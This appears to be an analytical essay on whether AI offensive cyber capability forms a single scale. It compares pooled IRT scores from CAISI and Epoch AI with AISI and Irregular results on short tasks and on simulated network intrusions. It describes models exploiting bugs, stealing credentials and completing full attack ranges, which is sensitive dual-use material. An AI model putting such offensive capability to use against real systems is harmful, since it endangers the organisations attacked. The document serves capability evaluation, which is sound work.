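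If a task's difficulty depended only on how long it takes humans, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on each one-hour task. Under that assumption, Nguyen and Fithian calculated that models would have either always passed or always failed the task in about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%. A 50% horizon therefore often means that a model reliably passes some tasks of that length and reliably fails others.

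That result is compatible with a single ability, because one-hour tasks may simply differ in difficulty. If so, models with the same horizon should tend to pass the same tasks. If each model instead reliably passes a different set, there is more than one ability. Nguyen and Fithian include this question in a checklist for judging whether horizons are valid, but they assume a favourable answer and don't test it.

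Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single difficulty scale can be useful even when human time fails to predict how hard tasks are. The *AIRTBench* puzzles may be an example, since different models mostly struggle with the same ones, but human time only moderately predicts which.

Similar growth rates also don't by themselves show that cyber and software skills are linked. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software results, and Peters suggests that the same improvements in training and computing power drive both. But if developers improved two unrelated skills in every generation, the horizons for both would lengthen and form nearly parallel lines when plotted against release date. Testing for a link requires comparing models of about the same age to see whether those with unusually long cyber horizons also do unusually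 well on software.

Lyptus has published its data, so researchers can test for a second ability. They could hide some of each model's results and see whether two abilities per model predict the hidden results better than one. The 15 models that Clark lists are few for this purpose, and those as weak as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would add very little. It would be most useful to compare models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, whose horizons are only six minutes apart, and see whether they succeed on the same tasks.

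## Statistical models that pool many tests

Evaluators can place different cyber tasks on a common scale by using human working time or item response theory (IRT), which estimates each task's difficulty from the results of the AI models that attempted it. With IRT, they can combine results from several benchmarks in one response matrix and calculate a single ability score for each model, even if few models attempted every task. An American government body and a research group both publish such scores for cyber skills. But the method gives each model one score no matter how many abilities the tasks require, so the score alone can't show that cyber skills form a single scale. Researchers have tested the single-scale assumption on other kinds of benchmark, with mixed results.

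### How CAISI calculates its score

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models from American and Chinese developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) charts them on one scale of cyber capability. The scale is based on the Rasch formula described earlier, which gives each model one ability and each task one difficulty.

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to points, as in chess ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A lead of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about three. The resulting change in the success rate depends on how often the weaker model succeeds. If it passes a task 10% of the time, a model 200 points ahead should pass it 26% of the time. A 50% chance becomes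 76%, and a 90% chance becomes 97%.

Under this formula, a given gap between two models' scores implies the same ratio between their odds of success on every task. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 overall and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 has 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of success on any task in the pool, whether a mathematics problem or a security puzzle.

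That seems doubtful for some of the benchmarks. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, GPT-5.5 solved 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 74%. Claude Opus 4.6, which has an overall score of 999, solved 72%. Some of the remaining problems may be faulty or far too hard for all three models. If not, FrontierScience has a much lower discrimination than the formula allows, meaning success on it depends only weakly on the ability the pooled score measures.

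The result also depends on how much each test counts. For the overall score in the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including cyber, and to each benchmark within a field. It fit the cyber scale separately and didn't state the weights. If the benchmarks count equally there too, one of the 41 bugs in *ExploitBench* has as much influence as seven of the 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks that CAISI assembled in CTF-Archive.

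The cyber scale combines these two benchmarks with older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in web applications. All four consist of puzzles or exploitation tasks that don't require a model to move through a company's network or avoid detection, so the pooled score can't show whether those skills belong on the same scale.

CAISI reports 95% confidence intervals, such as 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These intervals account for the limited number of results, but they assume the formula is right. If the tasks require two abilities, more results will narrow the interval but won't make a single number any more appropriate.

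### Results for three Chinese models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, gives no separate pooled score for cyber. Its only cyber result is a 32% success rate on CTF-Archive, the same as GPT-5.4 mini's and below the 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave DeepSeek only some of the puzzles and used IRT to estimate the full result. This is a sensible way to save money if one ability explains the results, but the 32% partly depends on that assumption, so it can't be used as evidence for it. If CAISI used its overall scale for this estimate, DeepSeek's results in mathematics and science also affected its cyber figure.

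The choice of benchmarks had a large effect on how far DeepSeek's model appeared to trail American models. On the tests DeepSeek reported itself, it looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's pool of tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't choose them to produce this result.

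CAISI gave GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, a pooled cyber score. It judged the model similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and below newer American models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Irregular found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but not on multi-stage attacks. CAISI's pool contains no multi-stage attacks, so the two models may be similar only on puzzles and exploits.

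The pooled score for Kimi K3 comes from *ExploitBench* alone, because Moonshot AI's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run. UK AISI / CAISI therefore give it a confidence interval wider than those of other models. The interval accounts for the smaller number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of cyber task than at exploiting browser bugs.

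The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on the simulated corporate network The Last Ones, which isn't part of the pooled score. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The three rank in the same order on *ExploitBench*, which gives some support for a common scale. But Kimi K3 had never reached code execution on any of the 41 browser bugs, so a reader who knew only its exploit score might not have expected it to complete the whole network attack, as it did in one of ten attempts.

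### Where single benchmarks disagree

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports results for the two main cyber benchmarks separately. It gives the share of graded results each model achieved on *ExploitBench* and the share of puzzles each solved on CTF-Archive.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

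Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind it on puzzles. GPT-5.5 is close to Opus 4.8 on exploits and 22 points ahead of it on puzzles. The top-ranked model and the size of its lead therefore depend on the benchmark. If CAISI had been able to test GPT-5.5 only on *ExploitBench*, as happened with Kimi K3, GPT-5.5's pooled score would have been much lower relative to Mythos Preview's.

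These results could still come from a single scale. Suppose many of the CTF-Archive puzzles are too hard for Opus 4.8 but not for GPT-5.5, while many of the steps in *ExploitBench* are too hard for GPT-5.5 but not for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 would then score close to Mythos Preview on puzzles and close to Opus 4.8 on exploits. Only a real lead for GPT-5.5 on puzzles would contradict a single order of models, and a five-point gap on 285 puzzles would arise by chance about one time in five.

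Alternatively, exploit building and puzzle solving may be partly separate skills, with Anthropic's models relatively better at exploits. Results for each puzzle would help to settle this. If GPT-5.5 reliably solves many puzzles that Mythos Preview reliably fails, while Mythos Preview is better at most exploits, a single ability can't explain the results.

The *ExploitBench* scores are also less certain than their reported standard errors suggest. CAISI gives most of them a standard error of about one percentage point, which is what roughly 2,000 independent results would produce. But there are only 41 bugs, and the 16 results graded on each bug are closely linked. Predicting how the models would do on a different set of browser bugs would require a much wider margin of error. Mythos Preview's lead would still be clear with that wider margin, but the three-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus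 4.8 might not be.

### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) pools whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method, which uses the two-parameter formula described earlier to give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Unlike CAISI's formula, this one lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and positions other models relative to them. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest general score at the time, 174.

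The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional benchmarks. It estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from general and cyber results together, then recalculates each model's capability from its cyber results alone. It repeats the calculation 2,000 times with different random selections of results to get a 90% uncertainty interval. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field before publishing a score for it, to avoid very noisy results. Kimi K3's pooled score from CAISI would not have met that requirement.

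An earlier version of the Cyber ECI, from June 2026, used about 15 benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed much of Mythos Preview's lead to large jumps on two exploit-building benchmarks, AISI's cyber ranges and a set of tasks on exploiting financial programs on a blockchain. It concluded that the model was a clear advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain because no unsaturated benchmark measured that skill. The index therefore mostly measures exploitation, even though it draws on more sources than CAISI's.

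The way Epoch AI divides tests into benchmarks also affects its estimates of a model's capability. It entered AISI's puzzles as four benchmarks, one for each level of expertise, but the 40 Cybench puzzles as one. Each benchmark score has equal weight, so AISI's puzzles could have up to four times the influence of Cybench's.

Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 leads the Cyber ECI among models that anyone can download, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI's assessment of 17 September also found it the most capable such model at cyber tasks, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Two evaluators can agree on a leader even if cyber skill consists of several abilities, as long as the leader is strong at most of them.

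### Fitting a scale is not the same as testing it

*CWE-bench* (2026) gave 11 AI agents four attempts at each of 250 security tasks intended to shift attention from attack to defence. A Rasch analysis of the results estimates the chance of success on a task of median difficulty at 77% for the four strongest agents, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 61% for the two in the middle tier and 42% for the five weakest. Even the strongest agent's estimated chance is below 50% on 66 of the tasks.

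The Rasch formula puts agents and tasks on the same scale, which average scores can't do. But this isn't evidence that the agents' skills form a single scale. When every agent attempts every task equally often, the formula always ranks agents by their average success rate, even if half the tasks test hacking and half test chess.

CAISI says it chose the Rasch formula partly for its "strong predictive performance". Good predictions are only weak evidence that there is a single ability, because when a pool includes both old and new models, knowing which models are generally strong and which tasks are generally hard is enough to predict most results. A better test would be whether adding a second ability improves the predictions, but CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 don't report this.

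### Studies that count the abilities

The most thorough study of this kind covers safety behaviour. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. They estimated one ability per benchmark for each of 134 models, then used factor analysis to see how many factors could explain those eight abilities.

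One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The one-factor model also fit very poorly. It scored 0.32 on RMSEA, a common measure of misfit on which values below 0.06 count as a close fit. On another measure, the three-factor model met the usual standard but the two-factor model did not. One form of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as firmly established.

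They checked this by fitting formulas with one to four abilities directly to the models' answers on 5,055 items. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the models and measured how well each formula predicted the hidden models' answers. Adding a second ability improved the predictions a lot, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little.

These benchmarks measure refusal and truthfulness, not hacking, so the number of factors found in them can't be assumed to hold for cyber tasks. A model that refuses more requests will do better on tests of harmful requests and may do worse on a test that penalises refusing harmless ones. The average correlation between the eight benchmarks was only 0.10. Cyber tests have no such built-in conflict, so we expect them to come closer to forming a single scale.

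The study's results on the Rasch formula may be more relevant. Within every benchmark, the estimated discriminations of the items differed by roughly a factor of ten, and a statistical test rejected the assumption that they were equal. CAISI makes the same assumption for its cyber tasks, where it may also be wrong. However, the Rasch formula scored better on seven of the eight safety benchmarks under one measure that heavily penalises complicated formulas.

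*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an analysis of one of these safety benchmarks, compares grouping the items by type of request with grouping them by type of harm. Cyber researchers could copy this design by comparing tasks grouped by stage of attack with the same tasks grouped by format, such as puzzle or simulated network. If format explained the results better, apparent differences between skills might be due to the kind of test used.

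### One dominant factor in general capability

Studies of general capability find much more in common between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on all the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. This is close to the 75% in the study of 156 models described earlier, although the two percentages measure slightly different things. However, parallel analysis, which is used to decide how many factors to keep, indicated five.

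Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mainly a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so size alone can make unrelated skills rise together. The factor was moderately correlated with size (R² = 0.47). When Kearns replaced the usual straight-line formula with an S-shaped one and included size, the analysis found two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one with 14%, instead of a single dominant factor.

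However, the S-shaped formula produced almost the same three factors when Kearns left size out. The shape of the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The new factors may also partly reflect difficulty. One covers simple tasks such as counting objects, which fairly small models can do, while another covers tasks with many steps, which are mostly limited to the largest models. Tasks can form separate groups by difficulty even if they all require the same ability, as in van Schuur's example of political participation.

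Two analysts could therefore find either one dominant factor or three in the same results, depending on the formula they used. Anyone repeating the exercise with cyber tasks would have to show that the answer didn't change with the method.

### The case for profiles

Some researchers want to replace single scores with profiles of several abilities. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that a total score hides differences that matter when choosing a model for a specific task or deciding what to improve. They divide mathematics into 35 abilities and estimate a model's level on each.

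Prunty, Tešić and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including memory, planning and social understanding, in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026). They had an AI model rate how much of each capability every test item required, then inferred each system's capability levels from the items it passed and failed. They mainly argue that employers need to predict where a system will fail. A system that fails in predictable places may be more useful than one that succeeds more often but fails without warning.

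This is a good practical reason for profiles, but it doesn't show that models have several independent abilities. Prunty and colleagues chose their 18 capabilities from research on human cognition, and Zhang and colleagues also drew up their list in advance. Neither group derived its list by counting the factors in AI models' scores.

Prunty and colleagues also found that the systems differed more across capabilities than across model families, which suggests that they have fairly similar strengths and weaknesses. If every model is good at recalling facts and poor at understanding space, a single scale can still describe this uneven profile by treating spatial tasks as harder. Several dimensions are needed only if the models' profiles have different shapes, for example if one model is better at recalling facts and another at understanding space.

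The same distinction applies to a finding about cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) covers more than 10,000 test items and reports that knowing about cybersecurity doesn't imply being able to attack or defend systems. This might mean that knowledge and practical skill are separate abilities, or that quizzes are easier than attacks. To tell which, one would have to check whether the models that do best on quizzes also do best in attacks.

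### Is a position on a scale the right idea of capability?

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson object that evaluators often adopt a theory of capability without saying so. An evaluator who reports an average assumes that every task is equally informative. One who uses IRT assumes that capability is a hidden quantity that determines the chance of success. The same results can lead to different conclusions under the two theories.

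One alternative treats capability as a list of skills that an AI model either has or lacks. A task may require every skill in a set or only one of them. If an attack requires both exploitation and planning, strength in one can't make up for lacking the other, much as in the formulas described earlier that multiply probabilities.

Jo and Wilson also describe a version in which some skills depend on others. A cumulative scale is the special case in which each skill requires the one before it. There are 16 possible combinations of having and lacking four skills, but a cumulative scale allows only five, from having none to having all four. If cyber skills form such a scale, no AI model should have any of the other 11 combinations.

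The skills approach requires someone to decide in advance which skills each task needs, and experts disagree about this, as the changes to Irregular's list showed. It may also be unrealistic to say that an AI model simply has or lacks a skill, because models often succeed on a task in some runs and fail in others. IRT handles partial success more naturally and doesn't need a list of skills.

Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state which theory they are using, but don't claim that any one theory is best. Their more serious criticism applies to all the theories. Psychologists usually treat a person's unexpected errors as random, but an AI model's errors can depend systematically on how a question is worded or how evaluators set up the test. A second factor in a set of cyber results could therefore reflect the models' sensitivity to the set-up rather than a second cyber skill.

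### The missing study of cyber tasks

No published study appears to have tested how many abilities offensive cyber tasks measure, whether with factor analysis, Mokken's method or a comparison of IRT formulas. CAISI and *CWE-bench* fit statistical models with a single ability to security tasks, but don't report testing whether one ability is enough. Whether offensive cyber skills form one scale or several is therefore largely untested.

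Part of the reason is a lack of suitable public data. Stanford AIMS Lab's collection includes a complete response matrix for *Cybench*, covering eight models and 40 puzzles. Each cell gives the share of a puzzle's subtasks that the model solved. All eight models date from 2024, and their average scores range from 0.07 for Llama 3 70B to 0.26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some differences in the data might indicate separate skills, though with 40 puzzles, chance alone would be expected to produce a few like them. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have almost the same average, 0.198 and 0.196, but GPT-4o solved a web puzzle on which Claude 3 Opus scored zero. Claude 3 Opus got two-thirds of the credit on a cryptography puzzle called Missing Bits, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top-ranked model.

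Eight models are too few to establish whether there is a pattern behind these differences. With so few models, the correlation between two puzzles has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 780 pairs of puzzles, many would pass that test by luck. For example, if exactly two of the eight models solved each puzzle and the puzzles had nothing in common, the same two models would still have solved both puzzles in about 28 of the 780 pairs. An analyst could easily mistake some of these pairs for evidence of a shared skill.

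A formula with two abilities would also have too many numbers to estimate from only 320 results. It would need three for each puzzle and two for each model, or 136 in total. Many of the results provide little information because these models failed most of the puzzles. The safety study had far more data, but its estimates were still unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and analysed each separately, the items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% to 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. They had to add assumptions about plausible values to get more stable results.

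More tasks would not solve the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* has 5,483 items but results for only five models, and its items test knowledge about cyber threats, not the ability to attack. A larger Cybench dataset would not settle the question for current systems either, since all its tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles and the best model tested solved about a quarter of the subtasks on average.

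CAISI's data may be more suitable. CAISI used 35 models for its overall scale, and its four cyber benchmarks contain about 400 tasks. If most of those models attempted most of the cyber tasks, CAISI could test whether adding a second ability improves its predictions. Thirty-five models might be too few to identify a small second factor, but a large one, such as a general split between exploits and puzzles, could be visible.

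### How general and specific abilities can coexist

AI models could have separate cyber skills even if their results show a strong general factor. Psychometricians often use formulas that include both. In the simplest version, a model's skill at one kind of task is its general ability plus an amount specific to that kind of task. A model might be very capable overall, but slightly better at building exploits than its general ability alone would suggest, and slightly worse at moving through networks.

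General ability is likely to account for most of the variation in skill when a study covers several generations of models. Suppose that general ability has a standard deviation of 300 points on CAISI's scale, and that the parts of skill specific to exploits and to networks each have a standard deviation of 100 points and are uncorrelated with general ability and with each other. Exploit skill and network skill would then look almost identical, with a correlation of 0.90 and one factor explaining 95% of the variation in the two.

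Among only the leading models of a single year, general ability might have a standard deviation of just 50 points. With the specific skills unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.20 and one factor explains only 60% of the variance. Knowing that one of these models is better at exploits would reveal little about whether it is better at moving through networks. A single number would therefore correctly show that this year's models are far better than those of three years ago, but it would be a poor guide to which of this year's models is best at a given kind of attack.

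Some evidence points in this direction. In Kearns's data, removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and made a few of the correlations slightly negative. Size is only a rough measure of general ability, so a better measure might lower the correlations further. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but significantly weaker on a software engineering benchmark that neither developer could have trained on. This gap would be surprising if one general ability explained performance in both fields, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

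Epoch AI's general and cyber indexes allow a broader check for a cyber-specific ability. A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 performs on cyber tests like a model with a general ECI of 160. If some models consistently scored higher on cyber than their general ability suggests, and others of the same age consistently scored lower, that would be evidence for a cyber-specific ability. The gaps would have to exceed the uncertainty in both scores and appear on more than one cyber benchmark. The comparison can't show whether cyber skills as a whole have grown faster than general ability, because Epoch AI adjusts the indexes to rise at the same overall pace. It also treats cyber as one field, so finding separate abilities for exploits, puzzles and network attacks would require results from each kind of task for the same models.

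## Isolated tasks compared with full simulated attacks

CAISI's pooled cyber score leaves out long attacks, so it can't show whether a model that does well on short tasks can also link them into a full attack. One scale may cover both if results on short tasks predict how far a model gets in a long attack, but linking may be a separate ability if two models are equal on short tasks and one is reliably better at long attacks. AISI and Irregular have tested the same models on short tasks and long attacks, and their results are the best public evidence on this question.

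### AISI's short tasks and ranges

AISI's July 2026 comparison used 70 short tasks: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

In the cyber range The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. The steps include reconnaissance, exploitation, stealing login details and moving between machines. Runs are so long that the harness condenses the record of the model's earlier work, so the model also has to keep track of the attack from that shortened record.

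Cooling Tower, the second range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), has seven steps and simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that it is bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had become the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

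The short tasks and the ranges differ in content as well as length. Cryptography is one of the main subjects of the short tasks, while stealing login details and moving between machines matter mostly in the ranges. A model could therefore do better in one format because it is better at the skills tested there, even if it has no trouble linking steps together.

### How small failure rates add up

Long attacks are hard to complete even if they require only the skills that short tasks measure. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each step, its failures are independent, and a single failure ends the run. Its chance of completing 32 steps is 0.95^32, or about 19%.

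| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Chance of completing 32 steps | Chance of completing 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 48% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 70% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 87% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | 93% |

A model that passes 98% of separate tasks would look only slightly better than one that passes 95%, but it would complete the 32-step attack almost three times as often. One underlying ability could produce both results, so passing nearly every short task but rarely completing a full simulated attack isn't by itself evidence of a second ability.

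If a single ability determines the results, the more able model has a better chance at every step and therefore on the whole attack. A long chain of steps can exaggerate that model's lead but shouldn't reverse it. It would be evidence of a second ability if one model did reliably better on short tasks while another did reliably better on long attacks that use the same technical skills.

In real runs, a model can often retry a failed step, which this calculation leaves out. If the model with a 95% chance noticed every failure and could retry once at the same odds, it would pass 99.75% of steps and complete 92% of the attacks. A model with the same success rate on first tries that never noticed its failures would still complete 19%. Recovering from mistakes could therefore make a large difference on a range but very little on short tasks. Irregular says in its description of *CyScenarioBench*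 that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence, follow a branching plan, or fix errors their own actions caused.

Steps also differ in difficulty. A model that always passes 31 steps of an attack and passes the remaining step 19% of the time has the same overall success rate as one that passes each of the 32 steps 95% of the time. Average step counts can help tell these cases apart. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps of The Last Ones over ten attempts. If all the steps were equally hard, that average would imply a 95% chance of passing each step and about two completed attacks in ten. Opus 4.6 completed none. Even with equally hard steps, this would happen about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that particular steps blocked the model.

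Comparing the two ranges gives clearer evidence that steps are unequal. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which implies about a 98% chance of completing each step. At that rate, it should have completed the seven steps of Cooling Tower in about 9 of 10 attempts, but it did so in only 3. The steps of Cooling Tower must be much harder for this model, or larger. Step size depends on how evaluators divide an attack. On The Last Ones, a 95% chance per step is equivalent to 83% per milestone. A step count therefore shows how far a model got in one range, but counts from different ranges aren't on a common scale.

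### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 the two leading models seemed to rank differently on isolated tasks and full simulated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, but completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI describes how some sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar results on a range of cyber benchmarks to argue that people were overreacting to Mythos Preview.

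The split looked wider in AISI's May figures, with six completions for Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5. However, Mythos Preview's six came from the newer version of the model, and AISI did not explain why GPT-5.5's count had risen from two to three.

Even at face value, the difference between 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 could easily be due to chance. If both models had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would arise about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The older and newer versions of Mythos Preview also succeeded 3 and 6 times, respectively, so their results on this range alone don't show that the newer one is better. If two models had true rates of 60% and 30%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI estimates that one full-length run costs roughly $85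 for Opus 4.6, so 42 runs of a model at that price would cost about $3,600.

GPT-5.5's lead on short tasks is uncertain too. Mythos Preview passed 73% of expert tasks in April, but AISI's 70-task subset has only eight expert tasks and its full set of 96 has at most 34, so a lead of a few points could come from one or two tasks. On the six longest of the short tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better than GPT-5.5 under the usual token cap.

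The results are therefore compatible with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview being close together on a single scale, but also with Mythos Preview having a real advantage on long attacks. Its completion of the Cooling Tower range fits the second reading, though AISI doesn't say how often GPT-5.5 attempted that range.

### Open-weight models in both formats

Better evidence for a second ability comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models on the short tasks and The Last Ones.

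| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both open-weight models compare less well with closed models on the range than on short tasks. The token cap on short tasks doesn't seem to explain this, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of tasks.

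A small difference in success per step, compounded over a long attack, might explain GLM-5.2's results. The model averaged 11 steps of The Last Ones in UK AISI / CAISI's later report, against 16 for Opus 4.6 in April. If all steps are equally hard, these averages imply that GLM-5.2 has about a 92% chance of completing each step and Opus 4.6 about 95%. On short tasks, the size of the gap would depend on difficulty. Under the Rasch formula, Opus 4.6 would pass about 63% of the tasks that GLM-5.2 passes half the time, and about 94% of those that GLM-5.2 passes 90% of the time. AISI judged the two models comparable at all four levels of difficulty. Whether it could have missed a gap of this size depends on how many of the 70 tasks were moderately difficult for these models.

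GLM-5.2's progress fits the arithmetic less well. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. If it had failed slightly more often at every step, it would have fallen behind Opus 4.6 gradually from the start. The sudden stall suggests a particular obstacle, which could be a lack of either cyber skill or planning.

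DeepSeek V4-Pro's results are more direct evidence against a single scale. It matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but scored below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as behind the leading models of its time in cyber skill, so it probably did worse than Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on the short tasks. If so, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Sonnet 4.5 rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test, which wouldn't happen if both measured the same ability and the simulated attack only required more steps in a row.

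This reversal calls for caution. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges, although results on the other ranges were broadly consistent. It also says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to optimize for them. A badly suited harness could do more harm over a run of 100 million tokens than on a short task, in which case the harness would partly account for the apparent second ability.

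GLM-5.2 also did worse on Irregular's long scenarios than its short-task results would suggest. Irregular wrote its own tasks, so a quirk of The Last Ones can't explain both findings, and GLM-5.2 probably has a real weakness at long attacks. It is less clear whether that weakness lies in planning, recovery from errors or a technical skill that the short tasks don't cover.

### Developers that report both formats

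Several AI developers have hired Irregular to test a model in both formats, which allows comparisons within a single report. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra has the most complete public figures:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Ten long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Attacks on real products | 15% | 38% |

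Astra is ahead in every row, which is consistent with a single scale. Its lead varies widely, but the short tasks leave little room for a large one. Models have also improved quickly on the long scenarios. When Irregular introduced its scenarios, the models that were recent at the time had solved none of them.

For Sol, the gap between formats is about what we would expect from multiplying success rates across the steps of an attack. A chain of eight steps at 85% each, or of 21 steps at 94%, would give its 27% success rate. Astra's results are harder to explain this way. If it really passed every step every time, it would complete every scenario, yet its average is 59%. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so most of its failures were on scenarios that it could sometimes complete.

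One explanation is that scoring 100% on a few short tasks doesn't mean perfect reliability. The whole set has only 22 tasks, spread over three skills. A model that truly passed 97% of such tasks could easily score 100%, but it would complete a chain of 17 steps only about 60% of the time. Another explanation is that the scenarios also require evasion, and Astra succeeded only about half the time on short evasion tasks. A separate ability to link steps would also explain the result, but these figures can be explained without it.

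The developer Reflection also had its open-weight model Beam tested on both isolated tasks and full simulated attacks, and rates the model's effect on cyber offence as "Limited" in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A single rating can't show whether a model is better in one format than in the other. Comparisons are also less precise when there are few scenarios. With ten scenarios, each counts for ten percentage points, so one that happens to suit a particular model can change its score as much as many real improvements would.

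### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted no way in, so the models had to find a route that the range's designers hadn't intended.

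GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. With 11 successes out of 11, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is probably above 75%. If Zero Energy has as many steps as The Last Ones, a model with that success rate would have to complete each step at least 99% of the time, counting retries. It would be unlikely to do so without recovering from most of its mistakes.

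The results look like a step on a Guttman scale, with one model below it and two above. But all three models come from OpenAI, and AISI has yet to publish results for models from other developers. Results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones earlier in the year, could show whether models that perform similarly on that easier range also perform similarly on Zero Energy. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't quantify the difference.

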